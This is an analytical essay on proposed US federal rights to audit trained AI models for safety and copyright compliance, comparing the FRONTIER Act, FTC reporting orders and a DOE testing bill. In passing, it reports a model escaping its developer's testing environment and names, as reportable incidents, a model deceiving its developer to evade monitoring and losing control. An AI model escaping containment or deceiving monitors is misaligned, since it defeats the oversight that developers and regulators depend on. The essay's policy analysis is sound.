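# A Federal Right to Audit Trained AI Models for Safety and Copyright Compliance

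## What an audit of a trained model is, and what federal law now allows

A federal right to audit trained AI models would give outsiders the legal power to examine an AI system, with or without the consent of the company that built it. Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would create some version of this right, but none had become law by early December 2026. Most of the bills fall into two largely unrelated groups. Some aim to prevent severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Others would help copyright owners find out whether a developer (the company or other body that trains or substantially modifies a model) copied their works in the process.

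### How training works and what it leaves behind

A language model begins as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. The developer gathers text from web pages, books, computer code and other sources, splits it into short pieces called tokens, and runs a program that feeds it to the model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability of the token that did come next. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold a great deal of information about language and the world. The developer then trains the model further on sample answers, human ratings and automatically graded tasks, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Image models differ in the details, but their training also produces a file of weights.

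A model's weights contain no list of the text it was trained on, so nobody can search them for a novel, though the model may be able to recite passages from its training text, sometimes long ones. To find out what went in, an outsider needs the training records, meaning the data itself and the logs of where it came from, how the developer filtered it and when the developer used it. Besides the weights and training records, the developer accumulates internal test results, incident reports, and messages in which staff argued about whether the model was ready for release.

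Most leading developers keep all of this secret. They run their models on their own servers and sell access, because a rival with a copy of the weights could offer the same product without paying for the training, and a thief could remove the safeguards. Some developers publish their weights, but few of them also publish their training data, partly to protect commercial secrets and partly because a list of sources would help anyone considering a lawsuit. The public therefore uses a model through a chat window, with filters and hidden instructions that the developer can change without telling anyone.

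An outsider can have different levels of access to a model beyond its chat window. Query access is permission to send the model inputs and read its outputs, but not to inspect its internals. Weight access is permission to inspect, run or modify the model using its weights. Records access is permission to see training records, internal test results and company documents, and to question staff.

### What counts as an audit

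In accounting and in most of the AI bills, an audit is an outside examination against a stated standard. An AI audit can examine the model, its records or the developer's practices. In practice, the term is used loosely. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying together as closely related activities. The differences matter for a legal right because each activity requires different material and produces a different kind of answer.

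An evaluation is a test or set of tests run on a model. For example, a tester might ask the model several hundred questions about laboratory technique and count the right answers. An auditor still has to decide whether the resulting score is acceptable and whether the test measured the right thing. The second question is harder. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which favours outside assessment, concedes that it "remains notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. An audit may include many evaluations, or none if its only purpose is to check whether a company followed its own written procedures.

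The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a House bill from March 2026, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, set rules for what the makers of the largest models must disclose about training and testing. Representative Don Beyer, the bill's lead co-sponsor, told Bloomberg Government that companies should not have to give away their "secret sauce" (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). Developers would still write the published reports themselves and choose what to say within the rules. Checking a report against the underlying records would take an audit.

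Subpoenas and court discovery give access to the records themselves, but they provide no standard for judging the records and no finding about what they show. A subpoena orders someone to hand over documents or to testify, and discovery is the process by which the parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other. The person who receives the documents has to work out what they mean, and in discovery that person must first have brought a case that survives long enough to reach that stage. These tools can still overlap with audits. Under the TRAIN Act, the main copyright bill in this debate, a copyright owner would subpoena the developer's records and then do the auditing by comparing them with a list of the owner's works.

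### Three possible holders and two standards

Congress could give the right to audit to a government agency, a private auditor or a copyright owner. An agency has legal authority and can handle classified information. A private auditor, probably licensed by the government, can hire specialists at market salaries and have them audit several developers. Copyright owners know their own catalogues and have an incentive to pursue the matter that officials lack, but they may also be about to sue the company whose records they are reading.

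A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the standard. A developer called Halden sells a chatbot and trained the underlying model on a crawl of the public web, a licensed news archive and 200,000 books.

Someone examining Halden's model for severe harm wants to know what it can do and what Halden does about it. The examiner might test whether the model could guide a person with some biology training through the steps of making a biological weapon at which amateurs usually fail, or break into a water utility's network if left running for a weekend. The examiner will want to run the model, preferably with the filters off, since a thief or a determined user would try to remove them. The examiner will also want to see Halden's internal results, including any tests left out of its public report, and to interview the engineers who approved the release. The 200,000 books matter little here,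 although the filtering logs might be relevant if Halden says that it removed papers on dangerous viruses before training. The findings will become outdated, because next month's update may be more capable.

A novelist who suspects Halden wants to know whether the company copied her book, and whether the copy came from a shop or a pirate site. No later change to the model can undo the copying. Her best evidence is a file list, a download log or a receipt. Running the model helps her if it reproduces a chapter. If it doesn't, she has learned little, because a model can be trained on a book without being able to reproduce it. Proof of copying would not be enough to win her case, since Halden will plead fair use, the US copyright defence that permits some copying without permission.

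Halden could pass one examination and fail the other. Licences for all its training data would not show whether its model endangers the water utility, and a model too weak to threaten anybody could have been trained entirely on stolen books. This is probably why the bills are separate. In most of them, agencies and licensed auditors apply the safety standard and copyright owners apply the copyright standard, but an audit doesn't have to be divided that way. A private auditor could check Halden's file list against the novelist's titles and tell her only whether there was a match, so Halden would not have to open its files to a likely opponent in court.

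### What federal law allows in December 2026

No federal statute gives anyone a general right to audit trained models. In early August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of bills in Congress, showed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which concerns sexual images published without consent. It listed the TRAIN Act and the FRONTIER Act as "introduced". The FRONTIER Act would require licensed private bodies to audit the largest developers. Two narrower bills with audit clauses had also only been introduced. One would have the Department of Homeland Security audit a company's compliance after a serious AI incident, and the other would require yearly independent audits of chatbot providers to protect children.

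Developers already consent to some outside examination. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary arrangements, and in a White House accord of September 2026, several large developers promised to hire outside auditors. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and has now been renamed twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm expects the new Congress to ask how the center's mission has changed since the renamings, and how recent leadership and staff changes have affected its capacity and independence.

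The FTC probably has the strongest existing power to compel disclosure of this material. In an overview of its authority, the FTC (2025) cites its power to investigate the "organization, business, conduct, practices, and management" of companies whose business affects commerce. Section 6 of the FTC Act (text on govinfo) lets the agency require companies other than banks and common carriers to file written reports and answer specific questions. The agency can use this power without suspecting wrongdoing.

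The FTC has already used this power on AI companies. In September 2025 it announced that its commissioners had voted 3–0 to send orders to seven companies that offer chatbots as companions. The template, *Order to File a Special Report*, gave each company 45 days to file a report sworn by one of its officials. Companies that had developed their own models had to describe the "data corpus" behind them and how they had trained, tested, red-teamed (deliberately attacked to find faults) and audited them. They also had to list the protective measures they had considered before release, explain why they had rejected any of them, and give the job titles of the people who approved deployment. An auditor with access to company records would ask for much the same information.

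The FTC's order still fell short of an audit. For the model itself, it called for descriptions and for documents "sufficient to show" what the company had done, so the company chose what to hand over. No one at the agency ran the model. The order was meant for studying an industry and set no standard for a company to pass or fail, and section 6 gives the FTC no power to block a model's release. If the answers revealed that Halden had ignored safety promises it made to customers, the agency could perhaps bring a separate case for deception. The novelist would get nothing, because section 6 forbids the FTC to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and the order told companies that confidential material would appear only in aggregate or anonymous form.

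Two recent court cases affect how freely the FTC can use its powers. In May 2025 the agency sent a civil investigative demand, similar to a subpoena, to Media Matters, a nonprofit that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on Elon Musk's platform X. The demand included "all data sets and code" needed to replicate the group's analyses, according to an October 2025 order of the D.C. Circuit (2025). A federal judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation for protected speech, and the appeals court declined to lift the block while the FTC appealed. The FTC then withdrew the demand, and the court dismissed the appeal on 4 May 2026, according to *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by the ACLU of D.C., which had filed a brief supporting the nonprofit. Media Matters (2026) adds that the FTC bound itself never to reissue the demand.

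The case therefore ended without an appeals court ruling on the full merits, and it concerned the FTC's motives more than the breadth of its questions. As a precedent, it would help a developer that could show officials were punishing it for its chatbot's politics, but it would be much less useful to one that merely found an order burdensome. Courts seldom refuse to enforce agency subpoenas, as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group critical of the FTC's conduct, points out in its discussion of the case.

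The second case changed who controls the agency. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, and she sued (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the President's power to remove members of agencies like the FTC (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). The FTC keeps its power to demand reports, but a President can now remove commissioners over disagreements about which companies must report. The same would presumably hold for a new AI commission, however Congress wrote its charter.

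Congressional committees can also subpoena documents and witnesses, and WilmerHale expects them to examine how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. These inquiries produce publicity and sometimes documents, but they do not give a trained examiner access to the weights.

### The congressional calendar

A bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters must then reintroduce it. The 120th Congress convenes on 3 January, according to the legislative calendar site Congress Countdown. The weeks before then are crowded. ABC News' *Congress returns for crowded lame-duck session* (2026) lists government funding, the farm bill, surveillance reform and the annual defence bill among the work outstanding in November. An audit bill that has only been introduced has very little chance of passing on its own.

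Democrats then take control of both houses. They had won 260 House seats by 4 December, with two races uncalled (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). In mid-November, WilmerHale put the Senate at 55 seats to 44 in their favor. Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills get a hearing. The FRONTIER Act has a lead sponsor from each party, so a new version of it could still survive the change in control.

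President Trump can still veto bills, however. Before the election, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost Congress, but added that the two sides would probably make deals at some point, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would currently need about 30 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate, so until January 2029 a federal audit right will in all likelihood need either the President's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

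## The case for audits by licensed private auditors

Supporters of licensed private auditors think their bill can appeal both to people who distrust regulators and to people who distrust AI companies, as it must to win votes from both parties. They argue that government agencies cannot hire enough people who understand the most capable models, and that agencies write technical rules so slowly that the technology has often changed before a rule takes effect. They also object to leaving audits to developers, who would be judging their own work under commercial pressure. They want Congress to define the result it wants, license private experts to judge whether developers achieve it, and require developers to hire one of them. The experts would compete for business and update their methods as models change, and the government would revoke the licence of anyone who did poor work.

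### Regulatory markets

The best-known version of this argument is in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic. It proposed that governments should require companies to buy regulatory services from a private regulator. The government would set the objectives and licensed regulators would compete over how best to meet them, according to a summary by Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

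Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, had already sketched a global version of the idea and applied it to attacks on the AI models in commercial drones. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and the 2023 title page lists OpenAI among Hadfield's affiliations. The proposal therefore came from people with ties to the companies it would regulate. Those ties are not an objection to the proposal, but they are relevant when one of those companies endorses it.

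The journal version of *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) distinguishes two failures. Governments have a "technical deficit" because they struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. Relying on industry to write the standards creates a "democratic deficit" because private companies then make choices about values that publicly accountable bodies ought to make. *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* (Hadfield and Freedman) gives markets an important role because the people who understand AI best are mostly the ones building and selling it, but argues that some things can be done only by a government.

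Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted licensed auditors in several states. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which is critical of the model, Connecticut has enacted a multiyear pilot and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. A California bill, SB 813, would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation, but it failed this session. The model therefore does not have much of a track record yet.

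### Who supports the federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the fullest federal attempt to put the idea into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). One of those four members, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, pointed to an incident that week in which an advanced model broke out of its developer's testing environment.

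A press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *What They’re Saying* (2026), collects ten endorsements. A sponsor naturally picks the kindest quotations, so the differences between them, and the reservations, are the informative part:

- Fathom likes the competition between auditors who answer for real-world results.
- Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment values a source of expertise outside the executive branch, and some insight into how developers use their models internally.
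- Samuel Hammond, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the fact that the bill leaves the rest of the industry alone.
- The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) calls it the strongest federal proposal so far, but wants clearer auditing provisions and wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.
- Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and adds that passing it looks like a heavy lift.

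OpenAI's support is narrower. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, on 9 September, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules without naming the FRONTIER Act. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments to state-by-state requirements, so that consistent standards would cover assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Six days later, at a roundtable with lawmakers, Lehane backed the Act's requirement for outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as support for parts of the bill and the company's first backing of a federal mandate of this kind.

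OpenAI's preferred design gives a government body the leading role. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the main element is a compulsory test by CAISI before release, although CAISI could not block the release and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI has accepted private auditors as one part of a system in which it also wants a federal test, so it should not be counted as a supporter of regulatory markets.

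### Three tiers of developer

The bill applies only to companies that have trained or started training a frontier model, which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. It sorts these companies into tiers by their gross revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including those of their affiliates. A company has the duties of its own tier and of every tier below it.

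| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the Commerce Department; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance |
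| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed auditor to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Normally every three months, large developers must also send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

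A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules and license the auditors.

### Compliance and adequacy

A safety framework is a developer's own written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. The bill provides for two different judgments about it. Suppose Halden, the hypothetical chatbot company, has grown into the top tier. In its framework, Halden promises that before each release, staff will ask the model 50 questions about biological weapons and will delay the release if the model answers more than ten correctly.

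The annual compliance audit would establish whether Halden did this. The auditor needs relevant competence but no licence. The auditor reports whether Halden has "substantially complied", where and why it departed from the framework, and how well its internal controls work. Halden passes if it asked all 50 questions and the model got nine right.

The licensed auditor has to decide whether 50 questions are enough, whether ten is a sensible limit, and whether a model that scores nine could still help someone make a weapon. This auditor reports at least every six months and looks at Halden's governance, monitoring and internal use of models as well as the framework. King compares the difference to the one between checking that a student has answered the essay question and judging whether the argument is sound.

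A company in the middle tier would get only the compliance audit, which gives it an incentive to write a vague framework, since that is easier to comply with than a precise one. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements might rule out the vaguest frameworks, but nobody independent would have to judge whether a middle-tier company's limits were adequate.

The bill is also unclear about where the licensed auditor's job ends. It defines an assessment as a judgment of adequacy, and it doesn't require the auditor's report to cover compliance. Yet the developer's follow-up report must summarise the licensed auditor's "determination regarding the developer's conformance" with its framework. This requirement may be left over from the draft published in June, in which one licensed auditor did both jobs. AVERI probably has problems like this in mind when it asks for clearer auditing provisions.

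### What counts as a catastrophe, and as acceptable

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
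- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The definition is also limited to a "single incident", so it would not cover a chatbot that harmed hundreds of teenagers one conversation at a time, or ten thousand small frauds unless a court treated them as one event.

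Licensed auditors then have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Because the test weighs risk against benefits, a model can pass while remaining quite dangerous. Suppose Halden expects its next model to be worth $20 billion to the economy in a year, and the auditor estimates a 10 percent chance that it will cause $100 billion of damage. If the auditor just multiplied the damage by its probability, the expected loss would be $10 billion, half the expected benefit, and Halden would pass.

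Few people would be comfortable with that result, and an auditor might well weigh catastrophes more heavily. But the bill does not specify how to compare deaths with economic gains, whether Halden's own profits count as benefits, or whether it matters that the people at risk are not the people who gain. The Under Secretary could answer some of these questions when writing minimum requirements for assessments. Without such rules, private auditors would make the sort of value judgment that Hadfield and Clark want accountable public bodies to make. It is also unclear whether any test could estimate the probabilities well enough.

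### What the licence does

Much of the argument about speed depends on the licence. An applicant has to submit a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it will use, its staff's technical qualifications, and how it will keep its methods up to date as models change. An auditor can lose its licence if technology makes its methods obsolete. Congress would therefore not need to choose a test that would still make sense years later.

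An auditor would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the auditor a reason to report problems, because a written warning protects its licence. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to report them. King argues that developers will avoid auditors with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. This is plausible, but developers might avoid strict auditors for much the same reasons.

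I think supporters somewhat overstate how far this relieves the government of needing experts.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses meet the standard. Someone in the Commerce Department must understand the methods well enough to make that finding and to notice later when they have become obsolete. The bill allows panels of outside experts to advise on this, but it authorises no money for the new office beyond registration fees, which cover only the cost of registration. King partly accepts this point and wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI as a source of shared testing methods.

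The timetable is also slow. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first auditor with spare capacity is licensed, a very large developer has a year to retain an auditor, and the auditor has up to six months to report. If everyone took the full time allowed, the first judgment of adequacy would come more than two years after the bill became law.

### The two access clauses

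The compliance auditor and the licensed auditor have separate rights of access, and the wording differs in ways that would matter on the day.

| | Annual compliance audit | Licensed auditor's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit | "timely access upon request to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for assessment and monitoring |
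| Limits the developer may set | "security protocols", including restrictions on note-taking, copying, retaining or removing materials, plus on-premises review and confidentiality | "reasonable security protocols and confidentiality requirements" that are "narrowly tailored" |
| Permitted reasons for limits | Trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security, public safety | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
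| Disclosure of limits | No specific duty, though the report must describe the information reviewed | The report must describe any material limit on scope, access or information |

The compliance auditor has the broader entitlement on paper, because it covers "all" necessary materials and the auditor does not have to ask for them. But Halden could confine that auditor to a room with a year of logs and forbid notes. The clause expressly permits these restrictions and does not require them to be reasonable.

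Halden could still make the licensed auditor work on its premises, if that was a narrow way of protecting its secrets. A ban on notes would be harder to defend, and if the ban delayed the work, the auditor would have to report it to the Under Secretary. That duty is probably more useful than the phrase "narrowly tailored", which the parties could argue about for months. But the bill provides access "upon request", so the auditor has to know what to ask for. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this access as available "at any time", which is broader than the bill's wording.

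Neither clause mentions model weights or training data. "Systems" and "records" may well include them where an assessment needs them, but the drafters could have named both, as they did in the part of the bill that restricts state audit laws. A developer that wanted to keep an auditor away from its weights could cite that difference.

### What happens after a bad report

Suppose the licensed auditor concludes that Halden's model could break into a water utility's network if left running, and that Halden's monitoring would probably miss the intrusion. The auditor sends the report to Halden and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Halden can't withhold it.

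Halden has 14 days to give the auditor a written account of what it has done or plans to do about the recommended fixes. The auditor then has seven days to give Halden a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, Halden must send the Under Secretary its own follow-up report with the main findings and the auditor's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment. If the auditor learns something between reports that overturns an earlier favourable finding, it has seven days to file a supplemental report, and a similar exchange follows.

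Suppose the auditor concludes that Halden's plan is inadequate. Halden has met every deadline, and nothing in these steps requires it to adopt a better plan. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check on progress, and must write rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action". Those rules might require a better plan, but the bill itself does not clearly make it a violation to leave a known problem unfixed. Fathom, one of the bill's strongest supporters, wants the government to have more tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

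If the auditor finds that the model falls short in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, without waiting for Halden's reply. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against a frontier developer of any size.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. But a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so the definition, read literally, could cover almost any serious danger an auditor found. Fathom evidently reads it more narrowly, and a court probably would too, but an auditor with 72 hours to decide would have to guess which reading applies.

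The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving Halden notice and a chance to fix the problem if there was time. The order takes effect when Halden receives it and lasts at most 45 days. Halden has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If both sides used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

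A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Halden can bring only constitutional claims to court before the final order. In return, developers get some protection from improvised government action, because no federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way.

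### What changed after June

Obernolte and Trahan had published a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It was nearly 300 pages long and also covered education, employment and research. Its audit provisions built on an Illinois bill, SB 315, as IAPP's *A view from DC* points out, and would have greatly expanded that bill's independent audit requirement. Licensed auditors would have reported twice a year and whenever the head of CAISI asked, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

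The June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, required any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to have a licensed auditor check both compliance and adequacy. In July the sponsors separated the two checks. They extended the compliance audit to companies with as little as $50 million in revenue, provided they spend heavily on AI, and limited the adequacy review to companies with more than $5 billion. They also moved licensing from CAISI to the new Under Secretary, dropped $100 million a year in funding for CAISI, cut the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and added the emergency orders.

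The main pressure for change came from the states. The June draft would have displaced state laws on model development for three years, and King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. The sponsors responded by limiting the displacement to a few subjects, including audits. King presents the other changes as a distillation that keeps the closest scrutiny for the biggest companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a technology trade group, also objected, saying the audits in the June draft could endanger trade secrets.

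The new bill also drops protection for whistleblowers. The June draft would have given employees who suffered retaliation their jobs back and double back pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the new bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Employees could still use the confidential channel for reporting safety incidents, which is open to the public, but it does not cover every violation or protect them from being fired. Trahan's office describes the bill as an update of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions", so the sponsors may have left employment law out to keep the bill within fewer committees. The omission weakens the audit system because employees can tell auditors which records to request.

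### Two gaps in the thresholds

King, who wants Congress to pass the bill, raises two objections to how it decides who is covered. Both hold up against the text.

A company enters a higher tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. King's example is a research company that spends well over $10 billion before it has anything to sell. With no revenue, the company would miss the middle tier as well as the top one, so it would need neither a safety framework nor an audit. It would still have to report incidents and publish a report when it released a model, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order, but there would be no auditor to warn of danger. Counting the revenue of affiliates helps if the company has a rich parent. Even then, the bill defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary" and omits direct control. This is probably a drafting error, but a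 lawyer could exploit it.

King would make either the revenue test or the spending test sufficient, which might bring in too many companies. A bank with $5 billion in revenue that fine-tuned somebody else's frontier model could arguably count as having trained one, because the definition includes the computing used in the original run. The bank would then need a licensed auditor however little it had spent on AI. Using only the spending test would exclude the bank while still covering the research company.

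The computing threshold is harder to defend. The Under Secretary may raise it above 10^26 operations but may not lower it. Yet the bill also instructs the Under Secretary to set the threshold to capture the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, in two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations today using a quarter of the computing, and the bill would not cover the new model. The emergency powers would not apply to it either, since they cover only frontier models.

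The problem is smaller for companies that also train much bigger models, because those models keep them in their tier. But their safety frameworks need only cover their frontier models, so they could leave out a small, efficient model that is dangerous. King suggests letting the threshold move in both directions, or also covering models that score high enough on benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. The first change would take a few words and seems to have no drawback.

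### No place for copyright

None of the bill's nine sections deals with copyright, and the phrase "training data" appears only in the section on state laws. The June draft came slightly closer, with a pilot scheme for a standard template describing models and their data. The fields in its summary include the training data's cutoff date but not where the data came from.

A copyright owner can't rely on the definition of catastrophic risk, even though "property" includes intangible property and the damages in a large copyright case can exceed $1 billion. The definition concerns what a model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack or a theft without human oversight. Halden's staff copied the 200,000 books themselves, before there was a finished model.

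The licensed auditor could therefore demand Halden's list of books only if the list was reasonably necessary for judging catastrophic risk, which it hardly ever would be. An auditor who found pirated novels while checking how Halden had filtered out papers on dangerous viruses would have no duty to tell the novelist. The assessment report might not mention the novels, Halden could redact trade secrets from the public version, and the bill exempts the government's copy from freedom of information requests.

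To turn the bill into a combined audit right, Congress would have to add a copyright standard, extend the access clauses to the records needed to apply it, and provide a way to report findings to copyright owners. Combining the audits could save considerable work, because an auditor with access to Halden's records would already be on site, and comparing a file list with a catalogue of titles takes far less expertise than judging whether a model could help make a weapon. But a combined audit would also give Halden a reason to fight the safety audit as hard as it fights copyright lawsuits, and would risk losing the bill's support from companies like OpenAI.

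## The case for examination by the government itself

Supporters of public examiners want government employees, rather than licensed private companies, to test the most capable models. Like supporters of licensed auditors, they think developers should not judge their own work, but they also don't trust private companies to judge their own clients. A developer could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year, which it could not do if an agency such as the Department of Energy examined its models. A government examiner might still go easy on a developer in the hope of working there one day, but the agency's budget would not depend on the developer's business.

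Government examiners could also use secret information to decide what to test. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that foreign hackers have broken into the office networks of several water utilities but can't get from there to the pumps. The agency would want to know whether Halden's model would help them reach the pumps, but it could not ask a private auditor to test this without revealing what it knows. The government could give some private auditors security clearances, as it does with defence contractors, but intelligence agencies would probably share less with a company that also works for Halden.

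OpenAI makes much the same point in its plan for a federal framework, which lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the government strengths that "no private company can replicate". The Institute for Security and Technology replies that these strengths are a reason for the government to run the evaluations itself, not for industry to help design the evaluator. It adds that with only about five leading developers to cover, a government assessor could be faster and more independent than a new market of private ones.

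A private auditor who finds a dangerous model has to persuade someone else to stop it, whereas a government agency could act on the finding itself. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a system like this, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a similar power in September. The bills that senators have introduced are weaker on this point.

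Compulsory outside audits also have broader support than government audits. On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media wrote to Senate leaders. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for safety standards set by the government and for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". A licensed private auditor could satisfy that request.

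### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. It has no revenue or spending test, so it would cover King's hypothetical research company with no revenue.

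The bill would require every developer of such a system to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over whatever the programme needs, such as the system's code, weights, training data, and detailed information about its design and training. This requirement is much more explicit than the FRONTIER Act's access clauses. The department could ask for Halden's 200,000 books if it needed them to test for danger, though it would have no duty to tell the novelist what it found.

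A company that refuses to take part may not deploy its system and faces a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. "Deploy" means giving anyone outside the company access, including by publishing the weights. The duty to take part begins earlier, when the company takes steps to start a training run, so the department could in principle test a model that Halden was using only internally.

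But Halden doesn't have to pass the tests. Suppose the department's testers find that its model can break into a water utility's network. They must give Halden a formal report on the risks, and the programme must develop recommendations for containing them. If Halden has taken part and handed over everything the department requested, the bill doesn't prevent it from releasing the model immediately. An official who wanted to stop the release would need some other legal power.

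This omission looks less like a mistake given the bill's stated purpose, which is to give Congress evidence for later rules. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including possible licensing requirements, and then update the recommendation every year. The Secretary would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

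More practically, the bill does not define what it means to take part, and it sets no deadline for the department to finish testing. Halden could argue that it had taken part by agreeing to a test scheduled for after the release. The department could disagree and keep asking for more material, delaying the release. With a fine of at least $1 million a day at stake, most companies would probably wait.

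The testers would also have to cover a very wide range of harms. They would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. They also include any loss of control, which the bill defines to cover a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, this would include a chatbot that replied in English after its operator told it to use French. The department would presumably ignore such cases, but the definition is little help in deciding what to test first.

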